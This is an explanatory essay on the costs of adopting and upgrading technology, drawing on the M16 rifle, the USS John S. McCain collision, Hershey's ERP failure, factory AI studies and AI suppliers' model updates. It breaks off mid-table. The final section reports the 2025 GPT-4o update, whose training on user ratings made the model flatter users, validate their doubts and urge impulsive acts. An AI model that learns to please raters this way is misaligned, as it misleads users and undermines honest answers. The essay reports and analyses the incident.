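The Army had not planned to give the M16 to most of its infantry. In 1963 it expected to buy no more than 85,000, mainly for airborne and special forces, while it waited for a more advanced weapon that never arrived. In December 1965 the US commander in Vietnam asked for enough M16s to equip the infantry battalions there. The request had a sound military basis. In a 1959 experiment, a squad of five to seven men with AR15s had matched a ten-man squad with M14s. The panel credited the rifle's automatic fire with helping units repel attacks, even with its malfunctions.

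Instruction and equipment did not keep up. In 1963 the Air Force and the rifle's designer asked for a brush to clean the chamber, but the Army did not place a contract for one until May 1966. In 1966 most infantrymen bound for Vietnam were supposed to receive eight hours of training on the rifle. The training did not require them to fire it on automatic or to "zero" it, meaning adjust the sights so that it hits where they aim. One brigade received its M16s ten days before it left. The Army also shipped rifles without their manuals because it had misread one of its own regulations.

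A technical team that visited Vietnam between October and December 1966 found rifles dripping with oil, carbon in the chambers, grit in the magazines, and extractors that nobody had replaced. It concluded that poor maintenance was the main problem. Two colonels who accompanied subcommittee members there in June 1967 estimated that at least half the men interviewed had had serious malfunctions, mostly stuck cartridge cases, and that about half preferred the M14. Many lacked a cleaning rod or a chamber brush.

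The Pentagon questioned 1,585 men that August and September and judged the rifle satisfactory and improving. In the panel's survey of more than 2,000 men in early 1968, most preferred to carry the M16 in combat, though many doubted its reliability. Of the men in that survey, 24% said they had received no M16 training before they arrived, and 28% said they had received none afterwards. About 23% were oiling their ammunition, against instructions, and 10% had never zeroed their rifles. Some riflemen still had no chamber brush, although there were enough in Vietnam.

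Bad maintenance helped cause the jams, but that explanation was also convenient for the Army because it put the fault on soldiers. Earlier surveys had stressed the rifleman's care of the weapon, and the panel concluded that improving the rifle deserved equal emphasis.

### The repairs

Colt had a heavier buffer ready by January 1966. The project manager approved it in July, and rifles with the new part began leaving the factory in December, 33 months after Colt's first warning about the cyclic rate. The Army had to fit it to the rifles already in use, and 16% of the men surveyed in early 1968 still did not have it. The Army did not begin its most thorough test of the new buffer until September 1967.

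In April 1967 Colt proposed plating the chamber with chrome, which protected it from corrosion and made it easier to clean. The Army approved the change six weeks later without running its own test, relying on a favourable Air Force trial of six rifles. The Army had sent twelve chrome-chambered rifles to Vietnam for evaluation, but a visiting team could find only two, and nobody had collected any useful data. This hurried change seems to have worked. Stuck cases became rarer after the first plated rifles arrived in September 1967 and had disappeared from Colt's factory tests by early 1968.

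The Army also banned a primer ingredient that added to the fouling, issued a better lubricant, and sent instructors and simpler written guidance to units in Vietnam. In early 1968 it allowed three extra days for rifle training before men left the United States, and it planned to move all basic training to the M16 by May 1969.

Changing the powder again proved harder. In May 1966 the Army approved IMR 8208M, a new DuPont powder that had worked acceptably in Colt's tests with both the old and new buffers. By July 1967 two government plants had loaded at least 149 million ordinary cartridges with it. DuPont had meanwhile altered its manufacturing process to meet the specification. In January 1968 a Pentagon test in Panama found that the powder increased malfunctions, and the Defense Department suspended its use in ordinary rounds. IMR 8208M pushed the carrier less strongly than ball powder did.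 The new buffer, which ball powder had made necessary, needed the stronger push, so the rifle now worked best with ball powder.

By mid-1968 the M16 malfunctioned about 3.4 times per 1,000 rounds, and more than half of these malfunctions were failures to feed, caused mainly by the magazine. It had been less reliable than the M14 in every comparison since the first, in 1958, partly because soldiers fired it on automatic about a third of the time. The panel called its reliability satisfactory provided that soldiers maintained the rifle, ammunition and magazines properly and the rifle had the new buffer and plated chamber. Ordinary cartridges also had to contain ball powder, and tracer cartridges, whose bullets leave a visible trail, had to contain DuPont powder because tracer bullets fired with ball powder had broken up in flight.

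### Approval covers only the configuration tested

The panel's conditions accurately describe what a test can establish. A result applies to a particular rifle, buffer, powder and climate, and to users with a certain amount of training. If any of these changes, the old result is only a prediction, which may be good but needs checking.

The new powder also met the written specification better than the old one, IMR 4475. The specification covered bullet speed and chamber pressure, but not pressure at the gas port. The rifle had worked because IMR 4475 happened to produce a suitable pressure there.

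An institution that approves an AI model for a task is in a similar position. It has tested one version with particular instructions, settings and kinds of input. An update that improves the model overall may still remove a behavior the institution unknowingly relied on, such as always leaving a field blank when a document gives no answer. A security approval likewise describes only the system as it was when the assessors examined it.

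The comparison is weaker for finding the fault. Engineers could fire two powders through the same type of rifle, measure the difference and design a heavier buffer. An update can change billions of a model's parameters at once, leaving the customer no single part to replace. A regression test can show that the model has become worse at a task without showing why. Tracing faults in the M16 was also hard. In June 1968 the panel still could not explain some of the changes in malfunction rates, and the Army had not ordered a full study of how the rifle's parts moved until that January.

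The Army also chose the new powder itself, after a warning from Colt. A customer whose supplier changes a model without notice is more like Remington in 1963, which was making cartridges for a chamber that no longer existed. But that customer can recover much faster than the Army did. It can run its regression test in an afternoon and return to the previous version the same day if it finds a problem and the supplier still offers that version.

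## The destroyer John S. McCain: new steering controls and too little training

The M16 reached soldiers who had barely trained on it, and half a century later the US Navy made the same mistake with the controls of a destroyer. At 5:24 a.m. on 21 August 2017, the John S. McCain turned left across the path of an oil tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The tanker's bow tore a hole 28 feet wide in the destroyer's side. Ten sailors died, 48 were injured, and the damage to the ship exceeded $100 million. The McCain's steering and engines were working, but its crew, using a touch-screen system that the Navy had installed the year before, had lost track of which station was controlling the ship.

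The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its conclusions in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The Navy gave its own account in *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* and examined training and equipment across its surface ships in its *Comprehensive Review* (2017). These accounts agree closely on what happened but not on who was most at fault.

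### The new controls

The Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, made by Northrop Grumman, put a destroyer's throttles on a touch screen and combined radar and chart data. The Navy wanted it largely to save labour. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica, report that a bridge could hold a dozen or more sailors and that the new system would let as few as three navigate the ship.

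Two sailors sit side by side at the main console. The helmsman usually steers and sets the speed, but the sailor at the next station, the lee helm, can take over either job. Sailors can also steer from another station on the bridge or from a compartment at the stern called after steering. In the normal computer-assisted mode, steering control moves from one station to another only when sailors at both press a button. In backup manual mode, any other station can take control alone, so sailors elsewhere can steer if an attack destroys the bridge.

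The ship has two propeller shafts, and when the throttles are "ganged", or coupled, moving one slider on the screen moves both. To hand over speed control, sailors had to transfer each shaft separately, which uncoupled the throttles.

The system had a record of faults. Eight of the first 12 ships to receive an earlier version intermittently lost throttle control when they changed speed quickly, and the Navy took nine months to fix the problem across the fleet. The McCain's system issued 63 alerts in August 2017 alone, most of them about steering. The Navy had waived the requirement to carry a specially trained technician, so the crew usually dealt with faults by rebooting.

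After months of false alarms, the captain distrusted the automated modes and preferred the backup manual mode, as did the captains of similar ships. The written guidance made computer-assisted steering the normal mode. By avoiding it, the captain gave up the two-button safeguard against accidental transfers of steering control.

### From 5:19 to 5:24

The McCain was overtaking the Alnic MC in the dark, in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The captain had switched the steering to backup manual mode at 4:36 a.m. At about 5:19 he saw the helmsman struggling to hold course against a current while adjusting the speed, and ordered the lee helm to take over speed control. He had not discussed this change with the crew. The times below come from the Navy's collision report, and the sailors' beliefs come from what they told investigators.

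| Time | What happened | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | Steering moved to the lee helm, and the rudder returned to the centre | The helmsman was still steering |
| 5:20:47 | The lee helm took control of the left shaft only | The lee helm was taking over the speed, as ordered |
| 5:21:00 | The helmsman reported a loss of steering, with the tanker about 580 yards away | The steering had failed |
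| 5:22:07 | The lee helm, now controlling both shafts, slowed only the left one | The throttles were coupled, so both shafts were slowing |
| 5:23:01 | After steering took control | The steering on the bridge had failed |
| 5:23:16 | A sailor on the bridge pressed a red override button, which brought steering back to the helm | The button sent steering to the stern |

The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current, so the ship began to drift left as soon as the rudder centred. It turned faster once the right propeller was pushing harder than the left. The captain remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudder at zero while the ship swung left.

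The sailor at the lee helm matched the throttles at 5:23:24, more than a minute after slowing the left shaft. Three seconds later, a sailor in after steering took control again without checking the console's rudder setting, which was 33 degrees left. The rudder briefly swung the wrong way before the crew could turn it right. The tanker hit the destroyer at 5:23:58.

According to the Board's findings, reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed the override button at the helm when they first thought they had lost steering. Soule writes in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the two investigations, that the helmsman thought the button would send control to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped the step of pressing it in the emergency procedure, believing the ship was already in backup manual mode,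 but the lee helm had taken the steering in computer-assisted mode. Nobody warned the tanker by radio or whistle.

Investigators never established who moved the steering to the lee helm. The three sailors nearest the console all denied touching the control for it. The system's logs showed no malfunction, and the Board concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control of the steering by accident.

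### Training, manuals and borrowed sailors

The helmsman had joined the Navy that February and had steered the ship alone only six times. The chief petty officer who trained the helmsmen had received at most an hour of instruction on the system. Sailors qualified for a post by completing a list of tasks, but the McCain's list did not include transferring control between stations. The senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand that procedure.

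Two of the sailors at the console that morning, the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate supervising the helm, were on loan from the Antietam. That cruiser was under repair after running aground in January and did not have the new steering system. The boatswain's mate received his McCain qualification on the day he reported aboard, and the lee helmsman qualified within a few weeks. The Navy's review found that the borrowed sailors had not received adequate training on the differences between the two ships.

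The manuals could not have made up for the lack of training. The Navy's operating procedures gave no steps for transferring engine control between bridge stations or for coupling the throttles, and did not warn that some actions uncoupled them. The technical manual did not explain the "ganged" indicator on the screen. The ship's own instructions did not cover moving the steering from one bridge station to another.

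Three months before work on the upgrade began, the Navy sent the McCain an assessment of how it would affect staffing and training. The assessment left out the training that enlisted sailors at the helm would need. The review contrasts this with the notice that a submarine received before a similar upgrade. That notice listed the posts whose qualifications the new systems invalidated, set out a phased plan for sailors to requalify, and made specific people responsible for tracking progress. Surface ships had no equivalent to this notice.

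### The design of the screens

Each man's screen showed which station had the steering, but in a small box of green text that was easy to miss. Most of the sailors interviewed by the Navy's review team considered the touch-screen throttle unusable and worked with a trackball and buttons instead. The team also criticised the crowded layout and the use of colour. It noted that Boeing deliberately kept conventional controls, and made them feel the same to pilots, when it introduced electronic flight controls on the 777.

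With two physical levers, a sailor can see and feel whether the throttles match. The Board wrote that physical throttles give "immediate and tactile feedback", as quoted by the military news site Task & Purpose. But poor design does not fully explain why nobody noticed the mismatch. Board investigators found that sailors on a similar destroyer could read the propeller displays from almost anywhere on the bridge.

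### What the Board named as the cause

The Board gave the probable cause as "a lack of effective operational oversight of the destroyer by the US Navy", which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The contributing factors were the bridge team's loss of awareness of the situation, its failure to follow the emergency procedure, and the ship's operation in backup manual mode. The probable cause does not mention the interface design or the borrowed sailors. However, the Board found separately that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, and the problem with the borrowed sailors falls under training.

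The Navy put more of the blame on the people on the ship than the Board did. An official U.S. Navy statement attributes the collision mainly to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, as did the chief petty officer in charge of the training. The captain did make serious mistakes. He rejected advice to bring a larger and more specialised team to the bridge earlier, and he rearranged the controls in heavy traffic. But the Navy's own review supports the Board's emphasis, because the procedures needed to train the crew did not exist.

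### The return to physical throttles

The Navy kept the system and first tried to teach crews about its weaknesses. It warned the crew of every destroyer about accidental transfers of control, and required captains to divide steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system, as the McCain's captain had been trying to do. From late 2018, captains had to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations.

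The Navy also surveyed crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, said their most common request was "just give us the throttles that we can use" (USNI News, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, 2019). He called the destroyers' helm controls "overly complex" and said that no Navy specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders decided much of it.

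The Navy planned to fit the first physical throttles in the summer of 2020, on the destroyer Ramage. It told Miller and colleagues that it would refit 32 existing destroyers over seven years, and build the throttles and simpler touch screens into new ones. That schedule would finish at about the end of 2026, but the refit has moved slowly on at least some ships. Sullivan (2023), in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*, describes sailors from the Fitzgerald training ashore in May 2023 on equipment their ship did not yet have. The Ted Stevens, which the Navy had chosen as the first new ship with the throttles, was delivered only in December 2025, according to ASDNews' *HII Delivers Destroyer Ted Stevens (DDG 128) to US Navy* (2025). None of these announcements gives the number of ships finished.

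By then the Navy had begun another change. In a Navy news article, Ell (2025) reports that the Delbert D. Black would be the first destroyer with new government-developed steering software, originally written for aircraft carriers. The Navy hopes that using one system on many kinds of ship will reduce the differences between them. The trainers warned that it would look and feel different from what crews knew. This time the crew trained before the installation, on a full mock-up of a destroyer's bridge where instructors could simulate faults.

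### Skill that does not transfer

The borrowed sailors had experience at sea, and the Antietam's crew had trusted one of them to steer, but little of that skill applied to the McCain's console. Their general idea of how a helm works may even have hidden how much they still had to learn. The chief petty officer cleared them for duty without full training partly because of their earlier qualifications, while the ship was short of people.

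Ships with the same system also had different versions of it, because Northrop Grumman kept improving it and the Navy could upgrade only three or four ships a year. *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, a bulletin from the Naval Safety Command, counts more than 20 different control consoles across the Navy and warns that an expert helmsman on one ship may not be an expert on another of the same class. To fill a gap on one ship with a sailor used to a different console, the Navy has to retrain the sailor first or accept the risk of not doing so. Each improvement to the console adds to this problem until every ship has it.

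An organisation whose departments use different AI models would have a milder version of this problem. Someone who moves between departments may bring habits that don't suit the new model, such as which answers to double-check. When a supplier updates a single model that everyone uses, the departments stay alike, but no colleague has experience with the new version to share. Relearning a model should take far less time than learning a ship's console, and mistakes will usually do less harm. Studies of firms that replaced their software measure the output lost during such a change, which the collision can't show.

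### The limits of a single accident

Too many things went wrong on the McCain at once to separate the effect of the new controls from the rest. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24. Two months earlier, the destroyer Fitzgerald, which did not have the new controls, had collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. Poor seamanship was enough to cause that collision. Other destroyers had used the touch screens for years without a major accident.

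The Naval Safety Command's bulletin describes four other occasions when crews wrongly believed their steering had failed. In one, control was still at the stern after the previous day's checks, and the sailor there tried to take control but sent it to the bridge by mistake. These incidents suggest that confusion over who has control is a wider problem. But the bulletin does not identify the consoles involved, so it cannot show whether touch screens make the confusion more common. The crews' preference for physical throttles is good evidence of how hard the screens were to use, but it does not measure how often each design leads to mistakes.

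Better evidence would come from comparing how often crews on ships with different consoles lost track of which station had control, including when no accident followed. The Navy was poorly placed to make that comparison because its system for tracking problems with major ship equipment contained no reports mentioning the new bridge controls until 2018, the year after the collision.

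## Company software and factory AI: the loss of output after adoption

Companies constantly record their orders, deliveries and sales, so their data measure the loss of output after adoption better than warship collisions, which are rare.

### Hershey's changeover in 1999

The American chocolate maker Hershey Foods spent the late 1990s installing enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which runs many of a company's departments from shared records. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) gives the example of a salesperson entering an order in the field, which can immediately change production plans, stock levels and work schedules, and produce the invoice. Shared records save a lot of copying between departments, but they also spread mistakes from one department to another.

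Hershey began the project in 1996, according to a Wall Street Journal report copied to a computing mailing list (Wesloskie, 1999, *Who's going to call Hesheys?*). Retailers wanted more precise deliveries so that they could hold less stock, and Hershey's old system had trouble with dates after 1999. The company bought 5,000 personal computers and combined software from SAP for the core records, Siebel for dealing with customers and Manugistics for logistics.

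Hershey Foods' *Form 10-Q* (1999) describes the changeover in two phases. In January 1999 the company switched over purchasing, the main accounts, production reporting and stock tracking at its plants. On 5 July it switched over almost everything between a shop's order and its payment, including billing, transport planning, electronic messages to warehouses and the records of finished goods. Hershey traced its troubles to the July phase. Faults in those systems stopped deliveries, whereas staff could often correct a fault in the January systems before it affected anyone outside the company.

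July was also just before shops ordered for the new school year and Halloween. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that Hershey had planned to go live in April and never explained the delay. An April launch would have left more time to find faults before the autumn rush. CFO also criticised Hershey for installing three suppliers' software at once. Hershey could hardly have waited until after Christmas, because the old system's date problem would have arrived first. Manufacturing AUTOMATION, a trade magazine, reports that to meet that deadline Hershey compressed a project with a recommended length of 48 months into 30 and cut short the testing of critical systems. Hershey's quarterly report does not confirm this.

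### Sweets in the warehouse and empty shelves

On 13 September Hershey Foods (1999) warned investors that the year's earnings could fall 8% to 10% below the $2.40 per share it had expected. CNNfn's *Hershey outlook turns sour* (1999) reported that the shares rose slightly that morning, to about $52, but had peaked at almost $76 in the previous year.

Hershey's sales in the third quarter were $1,067 million, 12% lower than a year earlier, and net income fell 19% to $88 million. Part of the fall in sales came from selling its pasta business in January, but the rest came mainly from incomplete and late shipments, which left some shops without Hershey products. Hershey had made sweets that it could not get to the shops, and its stock of finished goods had grown from $322 million at the end of 1998 to $427 million.

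Dash (2002), in *hershey's back on track*, summarises an investigation by the computing magazine Baseline that helps explain how this could happen. The software was set up for stock kept on pallets in a warehouse, under tight control, but in the rush before the holidays some was stored differently. The system could not reliably send out stock if its records did not match where the stock was. Hershey Foods (2000) said in a letter to stockholders that several years of growth had already left it short of shipping capacity, which made the difficulties worse.

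Baseline put the lost sales for 1999 at about $150 million. At Hershey's gross margin of roughly 40%, that would be about $60 million in lost gross profit. Hershey also paid more for freight and storage, and some customers deducted penalties, which Hershey disputed, from their payments. The project had cost $106 million by October 1999, and Hershey expected the total, including repairs, to reach $115 million to $120 million.

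The damage continued after the faults ended. Hershey Foods (1999) reported that its retail sales grew faster than the rest of the market over Halloween, despite the shipping problems. But it also reported that December orders were weaker than expected, partly because of the earlier failures. Customers who had received too little stock in September were apparently ordering less three months later.

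Recovery took about a year. Hershey changed its warehouse and order procedures and arranged to lease a new distribution centre, at a cost of up to $65 million, with the first part due to open in the spring of 2000. For the third quarter of 2000, Hershey Foods (2000) reported sales of $1,197 million, up 12% on the same quarter of 1999, excluding the pasta business from both quarters. The $130 million increase is close to Baseline's estimate of the lost sales, although some of it came from new products and higher exports.

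### The dispute over FoxMeyer

FoxMeyer, a Texas drug distributor with peak sales of $5 billion a year, did not recover, and failed in March 1997 after a period in bankruptcy protection. Its bankruptcy trustee, Bart Brown, sued SAP for $500 million in 1998. According to The Register's *SAP software "hastened" company's demise* (1998), Brown accused SAP of fraud, negligence and breach of contract, and had already sued Andersen Consulting, which installed the software, for the same amount.

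Both companies denied the claims. According to Tech Monitor, Andersen replied that it had delivered "an effective system" and blamed FoxMeyer's own decisions and a highly competitive industry. Computable, a Dutch computing magazine, reports that SAP said it had met all its contractual obligations. It adds that the trustee was also claiming $500 million from FoxMeyer's former auditor, Deloitte & Touche. The caption of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *In re FoxMeyer Corp* (1998) lists Brown as a plaintiff in another case, against the rival distributor McKesson and a dozen drug makers.

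A trustee's job is to recover money for creditors, so suing many parties is normal and is weak evidence about which of them caused the collapse. These claims and denials support only the conclusion that FoxMeyer, often cited as a company that software destroyed, had a software project under way while it had other serious troubles.

Hershey had just sold a business for $450 million and spent $310 million buying back shares in the first nine months of 1999, so it could afford a bad autumn. A company without such reserves might not survive a drop of the same size.

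### How long the dip lasts after a software changeover

Andrew McAfee measured a dip in performance in a study published in 2002. A computer factory had switched to an ERP system on a single date, so he could compare its performance before and after. Lead time, the time taken to fill an order, and the share of orders delivered on time both worsened immediately. They then improved gradually as people learned the system, and after several months both were significantly better than before the switch. The journal article *Enterprise resource planning* (2003) reports that this improvement took four months.

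McAfee found that other changes, such as the number of orders, the size of the workforce or the launch of new products, could not explain the pattern well. The study covers only one site and has no comparison with a similar factory that kept its old system. It is good evidence that a dip can happen and end within months, but not that this is typical.

Hitt and colleagues studied a much larger group, about 350 publicly traded companies that had installed SAP's software, by matching SAP's American sales records from 1986 to 1998 with company accounts. Adopters tended to perform better on many financial measures, and investors valued them more highly, but business performance and productivity slowed shortly after installation. Most of the installations were too recent for the researchers to say much about the long run.

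Earlier work that they cite found that firms took an average of 21 months to install an ERP system and 31 months to begin seeing benefits. If both periods start on the same day, the average wait for benefits after installation is about ten months, much longer than at McAfee's factory. The two waits measure different things, since a factory can deliver orders faster long before its parent company sees a gain in its accounts.

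### The productivity J-curve

Economists have a related idea, the productivity J-curve, named for the shape of a graph in which measured productivity dips before it rises. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) developed it to explain why productivity growth can be disappointing when a major technology first spreads. The paper focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, which many industries can use but which require changes in how people work.

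These changes are investments, but national statistics measure them badly. Suppose a firm's 100 employees each produce one unit a week, and ten of them stop for a year to design procedures for a new system. Output falls to 90 units a week with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics leave out the value of the procedures. When the procedures later raise output, measured productivity growth is higher than actual growth because they were not recorded as an investment.

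Using American data, the three economists estimate that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and capital combined, was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. They adjusted for unmeasured investment connected with computer hardware and software. In the 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the difference at 11.3% for the end of 2004, and found that the equivalent effect for AI was still small but growing.

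The J-curve in this original sense is partly a measurement error. At Hershey the drop was real, because shops did not get their orders. A firm that can see only its falling output may not know whether the drop is real, and may abandon a system that was about to become productive or keep one that was failing.

### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, tested whether AI causes a real dip in individual firms' output. They helped the U.S. Census Bureau design questions for a mandatory 2021 survey of factories and analysed about 28,500 plants. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017 and tracked the same firms' growth to 2021.

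The survey asked plant managers whether they used AI in six kinds of work, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and whether they used particular technologies, such as cameras that inspect products. The researchers combined the answers into an index and reported the effect of using one standard deviation more AI. A standard deviation reflects how much plants typically differ from one another.

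| Comparison | Change in total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants in 2021, after allowing for size, industry, equipment, management and other technology | 1.33% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Plants in 2021 whose AI use depended on whether they had the expertise | About 44% lower |

The first two estimates are modest, but may understate the loss. Well-run firms are probably more likely to adopt AI, and their other strengths could hide some of the loss. To try to remove this bias, the researchers based the third estimate on plant managers' answers about what held back their use of AI. They reasoned that lacking an AI specialist would discourage a plant from using AI without otherwise affecting how well it made its products.

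Plants that did not report a lack of AI expertise used slightly more AI, by about 0.08 of a standard deviation, and produced about 6% less per worker than similar plants that reported one. The method treats AI use as the only reason for this difference, so it multiplies the gap by about twelve to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. The same procedure gives the 44% figure for total factor productivity.

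Any other difference between the two groups of plants would be multiplied as well. The researchers checked for this in small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where AI expertise made no measurable difference to how much AI the plants used. Expertise should therefore not have affected productivity there, and it did not. This makes the result more credible but does not prove it. The size of the estimate has changed between versions of the study. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, which describes an earlier version, gives a loss of around 60 percentage points.

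The 44% loss reported by McElheran and colleagues applies to plants that would adopt AI only if the expertise was already there, about 3% of those studied, and they do not present it as typical. These plants were less likely than average to have digital records, so they probably had less data for an AI system to learn from. For most adopters, a loss of a few per cent is a safer estimate.

Other changes in the factories suggest that the disruption was real. Using the same method, the researchers found that AI use led factories to hold more half-finished goods, use more industrial robots and employ fewer workers. Half-finished goods pile up when one stage of production can't keep up with another.

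### Recovery, and which factories lost most

Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived grew faster over the next four years. Each standard deviation of AI use was associated with extra growth of 0.8% in employment, 0.5% in sales and 0.3% in sales per worker. Faster growth can mean that early adopters were catching up, although MIT Sloan describes them as outperforming their peers. The extra 0.3% is well short of the earlier 2% loss, but the comparison is rough because the two figures measure productivity differently. The researchers could not determine when the average firm came out ahead, because the surveys did not record when each firm had adopted AI. They also warn that the growth figures are probably too favourable.

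Older firms lost more productivity. Based on the study's coefficients, AI use was associated with higher productivity between 2012 and 2017 in firms younger than about 13 years and with lower productivity in older ones. AI users' advantage in later growth of sales per worker also shrinks with firm age and would disappear at about 45 years.

Much of the loss at older plants seems to have come from dropping good practices. McElheran and colleagues found that plants at least 25 years old used fewer structured management practices after they adopted AI. For example, fewer ordinary workers reviewed performance figures, and fewer knew the production targets. Much of a factory's knowledge can depend on such practices. At one American car plant the researchers describe, workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to improve the line for everyone who did that job.

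The researchers estimate that the loss of these practices explains roughly half of the fall in productivity at older plants, up from nearly a third in the earlier version of the paper. Similarly, the British army weakened proven methods between the world wars to make room for tanks.

The loss was smaller at plants that make a few products in a continuous flow, probably because steady production gives an AI system more predictable data. Firms trying to enter new markets also lost less, but those competing mainly on low cost did not. Within large companies, plants that did not use AI were about 40% more productive per worker when other plants in the company did. This figure comes from the same method as the 44% loss and needs the same caution.

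All of this evidence concerns AI from before the first widely used generative tools, which appeared in late 2022. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later article on the same survey, reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. A chatbot needs no new machinery and an employee can start using it in minutes, so output may fall less after adoption. But an office that reorganises its work around a chatbot also has to change its procedures, and can lose good habits in the same way.

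There is still little evidence about how generative AI affects whole firms. McElheran and colleagues cite measured gains in particular jobs, such as writing software and answering customers' questions. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI, but that result could mask a temporary drop in output, because the survey combines firms that have barely started using AI with others whose output may be falling or already recovering.

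### When an upgrade is worth the disruption

A dip in output may be worth accepting once for a system that will last ten years, but it is harder to justify when a better version appears every few months. The example below uses invented numbers and is not taken from any of these studies.

An office gains *g* each month from an AI system, compared with working without one. Moving to a new version takes *L* months, during which the office loses that gain and a further *c* each month to mistakes, retraining and extra checking. Afterwards it gains *g* + *d* each month, where *d* is the extra value of the new version.

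Over *T* months, counted from the start of the changeover, staying with the old version yields *gT*. Upgrading yields (*g* + *d*) × (*T* − *L*) − *cL*. Upgrading is therefore better when:

*d* × (*T* − *L*) > (*g* + *c*) × *L*

The left side is the extra value the office gets after the changeover, and the right side is the cost of the changeover. Suppose *g* is 10, *c* is 15 and *d* is 5, all in thousands of dollars a month. A three-month changeover costs 75, and at 5 a month the office needs 15 more months to earn it back, so the upgrade pays off only if the new version stays in use for more than 18 months in total. If the changeover takes half a month, it costs 12.5, and the upgrade pays off after three months in total.

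Now suppose a new version is available at the start and another appears every six months, each worth 5 more a month than the one before. The table gives the total gain over two years, in thousands of dollars.

| What the office does | Three-month changeovers | Half-month changeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old version | 240 | 240 |
| Upgrades once, in month 6 | 315 | 402.5 |
| Upgrades to every new version | 90 | 465 |

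If each changeover takes three months, an office that adopts every version spends half its time adjusting and does worse than if it had never upgraded, even though it always has the best model. Adopting every version is the best of the three choices when changeovers take half a month. The time staff need to adjust therefore matters as much as how good the new model is, and an office has some control over that time.

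An office that rents its model cannot keep an old version after the supplier retires it. If the replacement is no better and each changeover takes three months, a version that lasts a year, as Claude Opus 4.1 did, yields a net gain of 45, compared with 120 without the disruption. If versions lasted less than seven and a half months, the office would be better off without the system.

Nobody knows *d* in advance, and the model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes a constant monthly loss, whereas McAfee's factory improved gradually. It doesn't account for the time of year, although a changeover in April might have cost Hershey much less than one in July. It also excludes losses after the changeover ends, such as those from Hershey's weak December. An office can reduce the loss by running the old and new versions side by side for a while, but it then pays for both.

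The most important omission is probably that switching between similar tools is easier than adopting the first one. An office's first AI system may require new procedures and months of training, while the next version from the same supplier may need only a few days of testing and some rewritten prompts. Switching to another supplier, like the Pentagon's move away from Claude in 2026, is likely to take longer. Staff may also get better at changeovers with practice. Baseline reports that Hershey's later upgrade to a newer SAP system finished on schedule and under budget.

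## When the supplier changes the model: updates, faults and retirements

OpenAI and Anthropic have altered a model while keeping its name, served models badly because of faults in their own systems, and withdrawn versions that customers still wanted. Both companies investigated themselves and published their findings. Their reports are good evidence of why their tests failed, but weaker evidence of how much harm customers suffered.

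### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, finishing the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model had become sycophantic, trying to please people at the expense of honest answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

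The problem arose in the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to exploit this. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as adapting to the quirks of human evaluators without giving better answers.

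Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who received it with everyone else's. But thumbs-up ratings and user preferences are a poor check on a model that has learned to earn them. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results, launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

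OpenAI also did not announce the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. Its release notes gave too little detail. The company has since promised to announce even small updates to ChatGPT and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch.

The new model was in use for only four or five days, and OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem, but restoring the old model did not correct any advice the new one had already given. A manager who asked ChatGPT that Friday whether a reorganisation plan was sound may have received a more favourable verdict than on Wednesday, with no sign that anything had changed. A regression test of questions with right answers would probably have missed the change too. An office that uses a model to criticise its plans could submit each plan twice, once as if from an enthusiastic author and once as if from a doubtful one, and count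 how often the verdict changes.

### Faults in the servers

Anthropic's customers got worse answers for weeks in 2025 even though the company had not changed its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's report on three faults that overlapped in August and September. The table adds dates from Anthropic's incident log.

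| Fault | Models affected | When |
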